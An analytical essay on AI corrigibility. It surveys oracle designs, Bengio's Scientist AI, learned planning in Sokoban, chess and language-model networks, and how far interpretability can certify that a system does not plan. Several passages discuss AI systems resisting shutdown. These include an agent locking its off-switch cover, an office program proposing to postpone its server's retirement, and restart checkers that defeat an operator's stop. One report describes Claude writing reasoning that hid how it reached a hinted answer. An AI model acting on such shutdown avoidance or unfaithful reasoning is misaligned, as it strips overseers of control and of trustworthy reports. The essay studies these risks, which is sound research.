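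Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a purely predictive system might in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to give. They worry more about a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, because a good way to do that might be to make the world more predictable. Such a system would also have an ordinary reason to avoid shutdown, since it could make no accurate predictions afterwards.

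Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For example, a random device might hide one answer in a hundred from everyone, and an automatic process would later compare the hidden answer with what happened. The expected reward for an answer is then

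0.01 × (its score if nobody reads it)

The factor of 0.01 is the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction. In the bank example, it answers 10%. It has no incentive to manipulate its readers, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer.

The drawback is that the oracle answers a slightly different question from the one people usually want answered. Its forecast that a flood will drown 400 people means that 400 would drown if nobody saw the forecast. An emergency service needs exactly this information, even though the forecast will turn out wrong if everyone leaves in time. Such forecasts are less useful to a company that wants to know what its share price will be after it publishes the forecast. Training also requires cases in which the oracle's answer really was hidden, so an oracle that learns only from floods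 as they happen would need some floods for which nobody saw its warning.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people do read but which can only choose from a short list. With eight possible answers, it conveys at most three bits of information, too little for a manipulative argument. Developers have to be sure that every answer on the list is safe to act on, so the design suits choosing among eight known drugs better than asking for a new one.

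Both designs remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate readers if it cares only about its reward for the current question, but they can't guarantee that training will produce such an oracle.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to prevent AI systems from acquiring goals. His 2025 paper with Cohen and others proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not try to bring anything about. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are shorter and fit the data better. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories.

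Suppose the office's records contain the sentence "The off switch works", written by a maintenance contractor. A language model trained to imitate text learns to write what contractors write. The Scientist AI treats the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and assigns probabilities to the possible reasons. It might assign 0.7 to the contractor having tested the switch, in which case the switch works with probability 0.99, and 0.3 to his having signed the form without looking, in which case the probability is 0.6. Its answer is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 87%. It can model the contractor's laziness without becoming lazy, and it should also be able to model deception and the desire to survive without acquiring either.

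Bengio and colleagues call the Scientist AI non-agentic. In their view, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, "affordances" (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A program that sorts pictures by likelihood has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one category twice the weight. The Scientist AI is intelligent, but its only action is to report a probability. Each question has just one correct probability given the data and the initial weighting of theories, so the system should have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. It also keeps no memory between questions.

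Erasing a system's memory between questions would not remove a preference it learned in training, because that preference would be stored in the network's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Erasing the memory makes it harder for the system to pursue a plan over many questions, but only training can prevent the system from having the preference.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think that a network trained to predict would not scheme. A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Scheming would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. They say that this threat needs more research. They also expect the network's answers to approach the correct probabilities as computing power increases, which would make larger systems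 safer. But when they wrote, researchers had tried the methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

To deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, proponents of the Scientist AI would ask it to assume that its answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this doesn't require anyone to hide real answers. But if the assumption contradicts what the system has learned, the question may be conditional on something to which the system assigns zero probability. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. They therefore suggest having another copy of the system check whether releasing the answer could do harm.

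Bengio and colleagues concede much of Yudkowsky's point about plans. If people ask the Scientist AI for plans of action, the risks of instrumental goals could return even though it has no reward, because picking plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it and reporting what happened. People would carry out the system's experiments, but it would still design them, which is the part of science that Yudkowsky singled out as planning. Bengio and colleagues propose to forbid experiments that tamper with the sources of evidence.

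### From a proposal to a safety argument

The 2025 plan was to fine-tune an existing advanced model in the short term as a guardrail, a system that checks what other AI systems propose to do, and in the long term to train a Scientist AI from scratch. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to pursue the work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the safety of the central component, now called the Predictor. The paper presents requirements and proofs but no working system. One step must separate "somebody claimed this" from "this is true", and the paper specifies what that step must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it.

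The main requirement for the Predictor is that its training be "consequence-invariant". It learns only from a fixed dataset and an initial weighting of hypotheses, and what happens after people use its predictions never affects its training. The choice between finished Predictors must not depend on those consequences either, which rules out the kind of outer loop that taught Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners to cooperate.

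They then prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do that, and nothing in training rewards it. As a simplified illustration, suppose a disaster requires 20 separate underestimates, each with a 10% chance. The chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰ if they are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they have a common cause, such as a learned habit of playing down risks. The argument depends heavily on whether the data and training keep such common causes out. Separating claims from facts should remove one of them, the imitation of people who play down risks.

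The Predictor also checks its own answers before the surrounding software releases them. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it stays silent, then compares the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the risk is 1% with silence and 3% with an answer, the difference is about 1.1, so a system with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer. If the risk with an answer is 2%, the difference is about 0.7 and the system answers.

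Bengio and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse accurate predictions. It measures harm by what the available evidence would lead one to expect, which may differ from what actually happens. It also applies only to the Predictor, which others may still build into an agent. The 2026 design itself allows for some of this. It puts any agency that a task requires into separate code that people can inspect, and uses the Predictor to decide which of the code's actions may go ahead.

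*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. In its example, a software agent proposes to install a patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The agent in such a system may meet all four premises. If the agent proposes to lock the cover of its off switch, the Predictor has no stake in the outcome and should estimate the consequences honestly. But it estimates the probability only of the harms it is asked about, so someone must have included the loss of the off switch among them.

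## Networks that learn to plan without being built to

A designer can leave planning out of a system's program or out of the rewards used to train it. But a neural network's internal procedures come from training, not from the designer, and training keeps whatever raises the score. A network built without any planning component could therefore still learn to plan.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser, because it searches for network settings that score well. The network it produces is usually not an optimiser. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors because training selected it for accuracy, but it runs no search of its own. They call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it does run a search when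 used. They ask when training produces a mesa-optimiser and what its search will aim at, since the base optimiser's safety properties may not carry over to it.

### Why training might produce a search

The main reason to expect a network to learn search is that its training situations vary. Suppose a robot learns to deliver coffee in one building with 50 junctions and 10 destinations. A list of 500 stored responses, such as "turn left here for the kitchen", covers every case. For 1,000 buildings the list grows to 500,000 responses, and none of them helps in a building the robot has never entered. A procedure that reads a floor plan and works out a route takes up the same space for any number of buildings and also works in new ones. Training that rewards success across widely varied situations should therefore tend to favour the procedure.

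Other pressures favour stored responses. Search uses computation every time the robot acts, and a small network may not have enough. Training also changes the network in small steps, so it can reach a search procedure only if partial versions of that procedure already improve the score. If this account is right, planning should appear when tasks are varied and leave the network enough computation to search, and habits should be enough when tasks are narrow and repetitive.

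### A puzzle agent that plans its route

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. A level with 40 open squares and four boxes has about 3.3 million arrangements of boxes and player, so storing an answer for each one is impractical.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network carried information from one move to the next and ran its three layers three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of standard difficulty. An earlier type of agent, built to simulate future positions, solved 84%.

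Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to see whether it did better with more time to think. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, whereas a simpler network gained nothing. The board did not change while the agent waited, so an agent using a plain list of responses should not have improved. But a complicated set of learned rules might have produced the same effect.

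Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internal activity of an agent of the same design. They hypothesized that an agent that planned would represent two facts about each square: the direction, if any, from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained probes to read these facts from the agent's internal activity at that square. The smallest probes did far better than control probes that saw only the board, and each had only 160 adjustable numbers, probably too few to solve the puzzle itself.

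The decoded directions formed connected paths from boxes to targets across the whole board. Together they made a plan for the rest of the level, although it often contained a flaw such as a missing step. The agent built several routes at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it first laid out an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait, the decoded plan matched its later moves more closely.

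To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, alongside the results for random patterns of similar strength.

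| Layer altered | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore seems to plan in the sense of P1, at least within Sokoban. The evidence that it forms and follows plans is stronger than the evidence that it compares them, which consists mostly of examples where it replaced a poor plan with a better one. It also kept planning in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, whereas the robot with stored values could not adapt when the electrician disconnected its switch. The term "model-free" accurately describes how the Sokoban agent learned, but it is misleading about how the agent chooses its moves.

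Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which can refine its plan over several moves, the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero processes each position once, through 15 layers, and outputs a probability for every legal move. The full engine adds a hand-written search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone.

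The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not, because such puzzles are more likely to require looking ahead. A probe could read the destination of the third move (the player's next turn after the opponent's reply) from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

To test whether the network uses this information, researchers replaced its activity at one square with the activity from a slightly altered position, a technique called activation patching. At the destination of the third move, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. At the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, the average effect was enough to cut it from 50% to about 37%. The network's choice of first move therefore depends on where a piece will land two moves later.

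*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes recovered the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, poorly, so it appears to be near the network's limit. Jenner and colleagues had looked at only one line of play, so they could not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line and found that disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which is roughly what one would expect if it compares the two.

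Leela is a less clear-cut example than the Sokoban agent of a network that learned to plan without being built to. Its developers did not build search into the network, but they trained it to reproduce the move preferences of an earlier version that used search. Language models may be in a similar position, since they learn to predict text by people who often planned what they wrote.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

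A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

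Instead, they found that internal features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they injected features for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. In a sample of 25 other poems, it ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The interventions also changed the words leading up to the ending, so the model was writing towards a word about seven words ahead.

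Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download, and they disagree about how common it is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines with two different rhymes, then added that difference at one token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. One model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

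*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both a later word and the words that prepare for it. The largest model tested, Qwen-3 14B, met this standard in an easy case. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active at that point, and switching off such features made the correct "an" less likely. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

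The Qwen-3 models did worse on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger ones towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, and this changed the words leading up to it. But the changed words made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. They conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Steering at that word, as Maar and colleagues did for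 most models, could change the rhyme even if the model only uses the word when the next line is about to end.

This can't be the whole explanation, because when Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, the models still restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Some language models evidently choose a word a line ahead, and larger ones tend to be better at it. But many open models seem to write passable couplets with little planning.

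Models trained to reason at length can also write out their plans, so people can see them without a probe. But the written reasoning may also hide a plan. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to produce intermediate steps that led to it. To a reader, the model would seem to have reached the answer through those steps.

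### How well the theory fits

The Sokoban results fit the argument from variety, since the agent trained on up to 900,000 different levels. They fit less well with the idea that networks search because they lack room to store answers. Guez and colleagues also trained a larger and a smaller network on only 10,000 levels. The larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. If a shortage of storage drove networks to search, the smaller network should have had the smaller drop. The larger network also did about three times as much computation, which suggests that room to compute matters more than a shortage of storage. Nobody looked for plans inside these networks, so the comparison is only indirect evidence.

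Hanna and Ameisen attribute the effect of size in language models to the difficulty of learning to plan. A model has to learn to represent the later word and also how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. It may learn this only after it has run out of simpler ways to improve its predictions. Ordinary text prediction also does little to encourage planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training supplies the correct "an" and moves on to the next word. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistake, so Hanna and Ameisen suspect, but have not tested, that this kind of training encourages planning more.

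One network can also contain both search and stored responses, which the theory treats as rivals. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but a learned preference for safer play in the last layers then overrode its answer, often replacing a winning sacrifice with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the network's activity against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

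### What these networks do not plan about

None of these plans includes the network's own shutdown. Leela, like other chess engines, deals only with the board. The Sokoban agent's plan consists of directions for squares, and no square contains an off switch. Claude's plan for "rabbit" ends with the line. These systems may meet P1, but the experiments give no evidence that they meet P2 or that they value anything beyond the end of the game or the line (P3).

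The Qwen-3 results suggest that a model can learn one kind of planning without learning another. Models that planned ahead for "an" did not plan their couplets. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn such abilities piecemeal, depending on how common each task is and how much it affects the training score. If so, a model would probably not plan around a shutdown until some of its training had rewarded predicting one.

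A general search procedure is more worrying because it can apply to cases that training never included. The Sokoban agent found routes through layouts it had never seen. If training also included squares where an operator stopped the agent, the agent would presumably learn to plan routes around them, as the gridworld planner did with a search its programmers wrote. Developers who left planning out of the design could then have a system that also meets P2 and P3, because they gave it a more realistic world and a longer task.

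### Whether inspection could certify an absence

A developer who relies on a network not to plan would want to confirm that it doesn't. The obvious method is interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, but it is much better at finding plans than at ruling them out.

Researchers can only look for plans in a form they have thought of. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that the Sokoban agent would represent its plan square by square. If it had used some other form, their probes would have found little, and they might have wrongly concluded that the agent did not plan.

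They also have to intervene in the right places. Ma and Rui tried to find which of Gemma-3-27B's attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the outputs of the three most likely heads together had almost none. When they replaced five, the model switched to the new rhyme 46% of the time. An examiner who stopped at three would have reported that these heads did not matter. One hundred heads can form about 75 million sets of five, too many to test. Ma and Rui found the right five because those heads attended unusually strongly to the rhyming word.

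The opposite mistake is to treat any information a network holds about its future outputs as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs, although the task requires no planning. Similarly, Ma and Rui's probes found the rhyme at the line break in models that did not use it there. An examiner who rejected every network whose future outputs a probe could predict would reject many that do not plan.

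Behavioural tests can't fill the gap. Someone who watched Leela fail a checkmate puzzle would naturally conclude that it had not found the checkmate, even if its middle layers had. Further training that weakened the preference for safe play might then seem to create an ability the network already had.

Examiners also can't inspect every situation. If a network plans in one situation in a thousand, someone who inspects 100 situations at random has about a 90% chance of missing the planning. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need to inspect about 3,000 situations and find no planning, using a method that never overlooks it. When Anthropic published its rhyme results, its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work.

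A system's structure can provide firmer guarantees about how far it can plan. A program that looks up every response in a table can't plan when it acts, and anyone can check this by inspecting the program. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers, which may be why Leela's look-ahead fades around the seventh move. That limits how far the network can plan in one pass, but it doesn't rule out planning, and the limit no longer holds once the network has a memory or runs in a loop.

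Developers may be able to settle for a narrower certificate, stating only that the system does not predict its own shutdown. Examiners would still have to show that something is absent, but they would know which concept to look for and could concentrate on situations that involve an off switch. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could trace a broad action, such as a refusal, back to the internal features that caused it. If a system had locked the cover of its switch, tracing might reveal whether a prediction of shutdown had contributed. There would be no such action to trace in a system that had never touched its switch.

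## How much capability is available without long-horizon planning

Showing that a system does not predict its own shutdown is useful only if the system can do difficult work. The strong form of the claim about non-planning agents is that they can do such work without predicting their own shutdown. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2021, and later evidence partly supports each of them.

### Whether skills carry over from one task to another

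Ngo imagined an agent trained to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days, to show how a system's understanding could far exceed its ability to pursue goals. The agent would be very good at finding patterns in its data, but if left running for a week or a month, it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of what it was writing in a long text. He argued that keeping track of a task over a long period is a specific skill, which an agent will lack if it never gains it in training. He thought humans were a misleading guide because they evolved in environments where they had to survive all day rather than solve mathematics problems.

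Yudkowsky replied that different tasks draw on the same underlying skills, so training a system to drive red cars very well also brings it close to driving blue ones. People do mathematics with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, so he thought it plausible that a system trained on mathematics could learn to manipulate people.

Yudkowsky counted a cap on a system's attention span among the obvious ways to reduce the danger, provided that developers raised it slowly and no further than the job required. But he expected such caps to fail in two ways. First, information leaks past them. A robot that forgets everything each evening can still read a note it left on the door the day before. Second, a skill learned within the cap may work beyond it. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, was trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens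 and coped with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. If Ngo's scientific agent trained on one-day experiments and its skill stretched tenfold, it would still be coherent after a week.

Yudkowsky also asked what anyone would do with a system weakened in this way, arguing that a safe system is easy to build if it doesn't have to be capable. He wanted a system that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which is an unusually high standard. A company that wants better batteries would need less capability, and Ngo expected people to first use such systems to create wealth and do useful science.

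Yudkowsky thought a superhuman theorem prover would need an outer framework to direct its search, as the game-playing program AlphaZero has, but he conceded that this framework might be powerful without containing any model of itself. He also granted that a general AI system with the intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

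The comparison with cars is about ability. Yudkowsky granted that a system built to drive red cars might never drive a blue one, but he worried about what would happen if something directed its skill at blue cars. Transfer between tasks is therefore a reason to expect planning (P1) and the means of preventing shutdown (P4) to spread from the tasks developers train on to others. It is a much weaker reason to expect a system to start valuing what happens after its own shutdown (P3).

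### What game-playing networks lose without search

Go and chess programs allow a direct test, because researchers can switch off the planning and measure how well they still play. These programs have a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points.

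Search added about 2,000 Elo points to the playing strength of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, according to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019). With that gap, the network alone should win about one game in 100,000 against the full system, but it was still a strong player by human standards. KataGo, a later Go program, plays like a weak professional without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman once it explores more than 128 continuations per move. With 512, it would be over 600 Elo points above the best human player.

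In chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to replace search with training. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, rate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on the resulting 15.3 billion ratings. To play, a program asks the network to rate each legal move and chooses the highest. Like the robot with stored values, it compares learned scores and runs no explicit simulation. In a tournament among programs, the ratings were:

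| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 2,299 | |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | | 2,711 |

The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that this label goes further than the evidence. Online ratings are well above formal tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits where grandmasters earn their titles. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, and that other programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

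Networks have improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that reaches 2,466 without search, on a scale the paper anchors to the transformer's 2,299. That is about the same as AlphaZero's rating with search. But the same network added more than 100 points to the full Leela engine, so the searching program improved too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured one small network at several levels of search. On that paper's own scale, the network rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first hundred searches added about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase added about 140.

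Yudkowsky had predicted that dangerous systems would have a dial of this kind. Operators could make MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, search more deeply, but they couldn't do that with GPT-3. This matters for corrigibility because a network's behaviour without search is a poor guide to what it can do once somebody adds search.

These results show that a system can be very capable without searching when it acts. They do not show that it can become so capable without planning at any stage, because a searching program produced the training data for both the transformer and Chessformer. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their network is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. Miłosz and colleagues tried to surpass the teacher by training a searchless network through play against itself. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing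 strength was the same or slightly higher. The network learned to favor winning moves that it already ranked near the top, but none that it had nearly ruled out. The experiment was short, but it suggests that finding new strategies is harder than learning those a search has already found.

The planning may also happen inside the network, as the studies of Leela indicate. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network trained to predict future positions as well as its next move. This network beat one trained only on the next move by 653 points and a program with explicit search by 542.

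The DeepMind transformer sometimes drew or even lost games from overwhelmingly winning positions, a weakness that is especially relevant to long tasks. In such positions it rated several moves as certain to win, and because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish, a program that searches ahead, choose among the top moves once all of them looked winning.

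### How tasks get longer without a planner

A system can come to complete much longer tasks without any new planning component, simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose that a task consists of t steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the system succeeds with probability pᵗ, and its chance of success falls to s after

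ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With a step accuracy of 99%, the chance of success is even after about 69 steps. With 99.9%, it is even after about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, hardly visible in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress on short tests can look slow while the tasks that models can complete get rapidly longer. The paper also tests whether the formula's assumptions hold for language models. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training, so any errors came from carrying out the steps.

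All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake. Accuracy on single steps also fell as the task went on, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

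Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, could not do four additions, while its reasoning version, R1, did more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Longer reasoning gives language models something like the dial that Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked.

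Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Real tasks offer many possible actions and several good plans. They also let a system notice and correct its mistakes, which the formula does not account for. The experiment still weakens one argument for safety. If a system loses coherence after a week because small errors accumulate, developers who reduce its error rate for ordinary reasons will also make it stay coherent for longer.

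METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, measures the same trend on more realistic tasks, mainly in software. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025 METR found that this figure was doubling about every seven months. Its update *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's ability.

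A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. More importantly for P3, METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, not how far ahead the outcomes that affect its choices lie. A model could work through a long checklist while choosing each action only for its effect on the current item. The two measures are easy to confuse because both are called horizons.

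This record fits Ngo's account of the cause better than his hopes for the result. Models did lack persistence at first, but long tasks are valuable, so developers had a strong reason to make them more persistent.

### Loops, notes and delegation

Suppose an office uses a program to organise its 30-day move to a new building. Each morning the program starts a fresh copy of a language model, gives it a file of notes, and prompts it for the most useful thing to do that day. The program carries out the answer, adds the result to the notes, and discards the copy in the evening. No copy runs for more than a day or remembers earlier days, but the program as a whole pursues one goal for a month.

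On day 12 the notes include the technicians' plan to retire the program's server on day 20. That morning's copy may propose asking for a postponement or transferring the program to another machine, because either would help the move. The copy itself gains nothing from either, since it will be gone by evening. P3 is true of the whole program but need not be true of any copy, because the long-term goal is in the notes and in the question asked each morning. This is the leak that Yudkowsky warned about, but here the designers created it deliberately. They could avoid it by asking for the next item on a list that people had approved, but then people would have to write the list.

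Delegation has a similar effect. A coordinating program could divide the move into 100 jobs and give each to a separate model, with the move succeeding only if every job does. If each job succeeds 99% of the time, the move succeeds only about 37% of the time. Adding a checker that catches nine in ten failures and has those jobs redone successfully cuts the failure rate for each job to 0.1%. The move then succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the models are no more capable and don't need to know what the others are doing.

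The checker can also undermine shutdown without planning anything. If an operator stops one of the models, the checker detects an unfinished job and restarts it, unless it can distinguish an instruction to stop from a failure. Ordinary server software already restarts programs that stop unexpectedly. The automatic restarts that make a system reliable may therefore also make it hard to stop, even if none of its parts plan ahead.

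### AI services and the pressure to automate them

Eric Drexler made the best-known case for building advanced AI from limited systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that it could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. One service might design circuits, another test them, and others develop new services. Together, he claimed, they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could do, including improving AI itself, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal. People would choose what the services were for and could inspect what passed between them.

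The office program shows a weakness in this proposal. Its parts are services in roughly Drexler's sense, but it becomes an agent once a program, instead of a person, reads the notes and decides what to request next. If an employee made that decision each morning, she would be doing the long-term planning and could stop it by not making the next request.

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that developers will be under pressure to remove that employee. One reason is economic. If a system takes ten seconds per step and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, 600 steps take 100 minutes without approval and nearly 52 hours with it. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on will learn more than one that takes whatever it receives.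 The search in Braun's program does this on a small scale by choosing which continuations to explore.

Gwern shows that there is pressure to remove human approval, but rules and liability can counteract it. Hospitals and airlines pay for human approval where mistakes have serious consequences. The pressure is strongest where steps are quick and numerous and a human supervisor adds the most delay. Drexler's arrangement seems feasible for one careful organisation but much harder to maintain among competitors.

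### Which of the four premises capability restores first

P4 is the missing premise most likely to hold again. A more capable agent finds more ways of achieving things, including ways to prevent shutdown, and it can disable a switch with less effort.

A few lines of code can add planning to a system that lacks it, and this can raise its Elo rating by hundreds of points. Networks also sometimes learn to plan without being designed to. Systems can remain non-planning where stored responses are good enough, as they may be for sorting mail.

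Whether P2 returns depends more on how broad a system is than on how strong it is. Unlike a chess engine, a general assistant that manages an office's computers has to know that people can stop programs, and it is itself a program. Narrowness therefore looks like the most durable of these protections, as long as the work is narrow.

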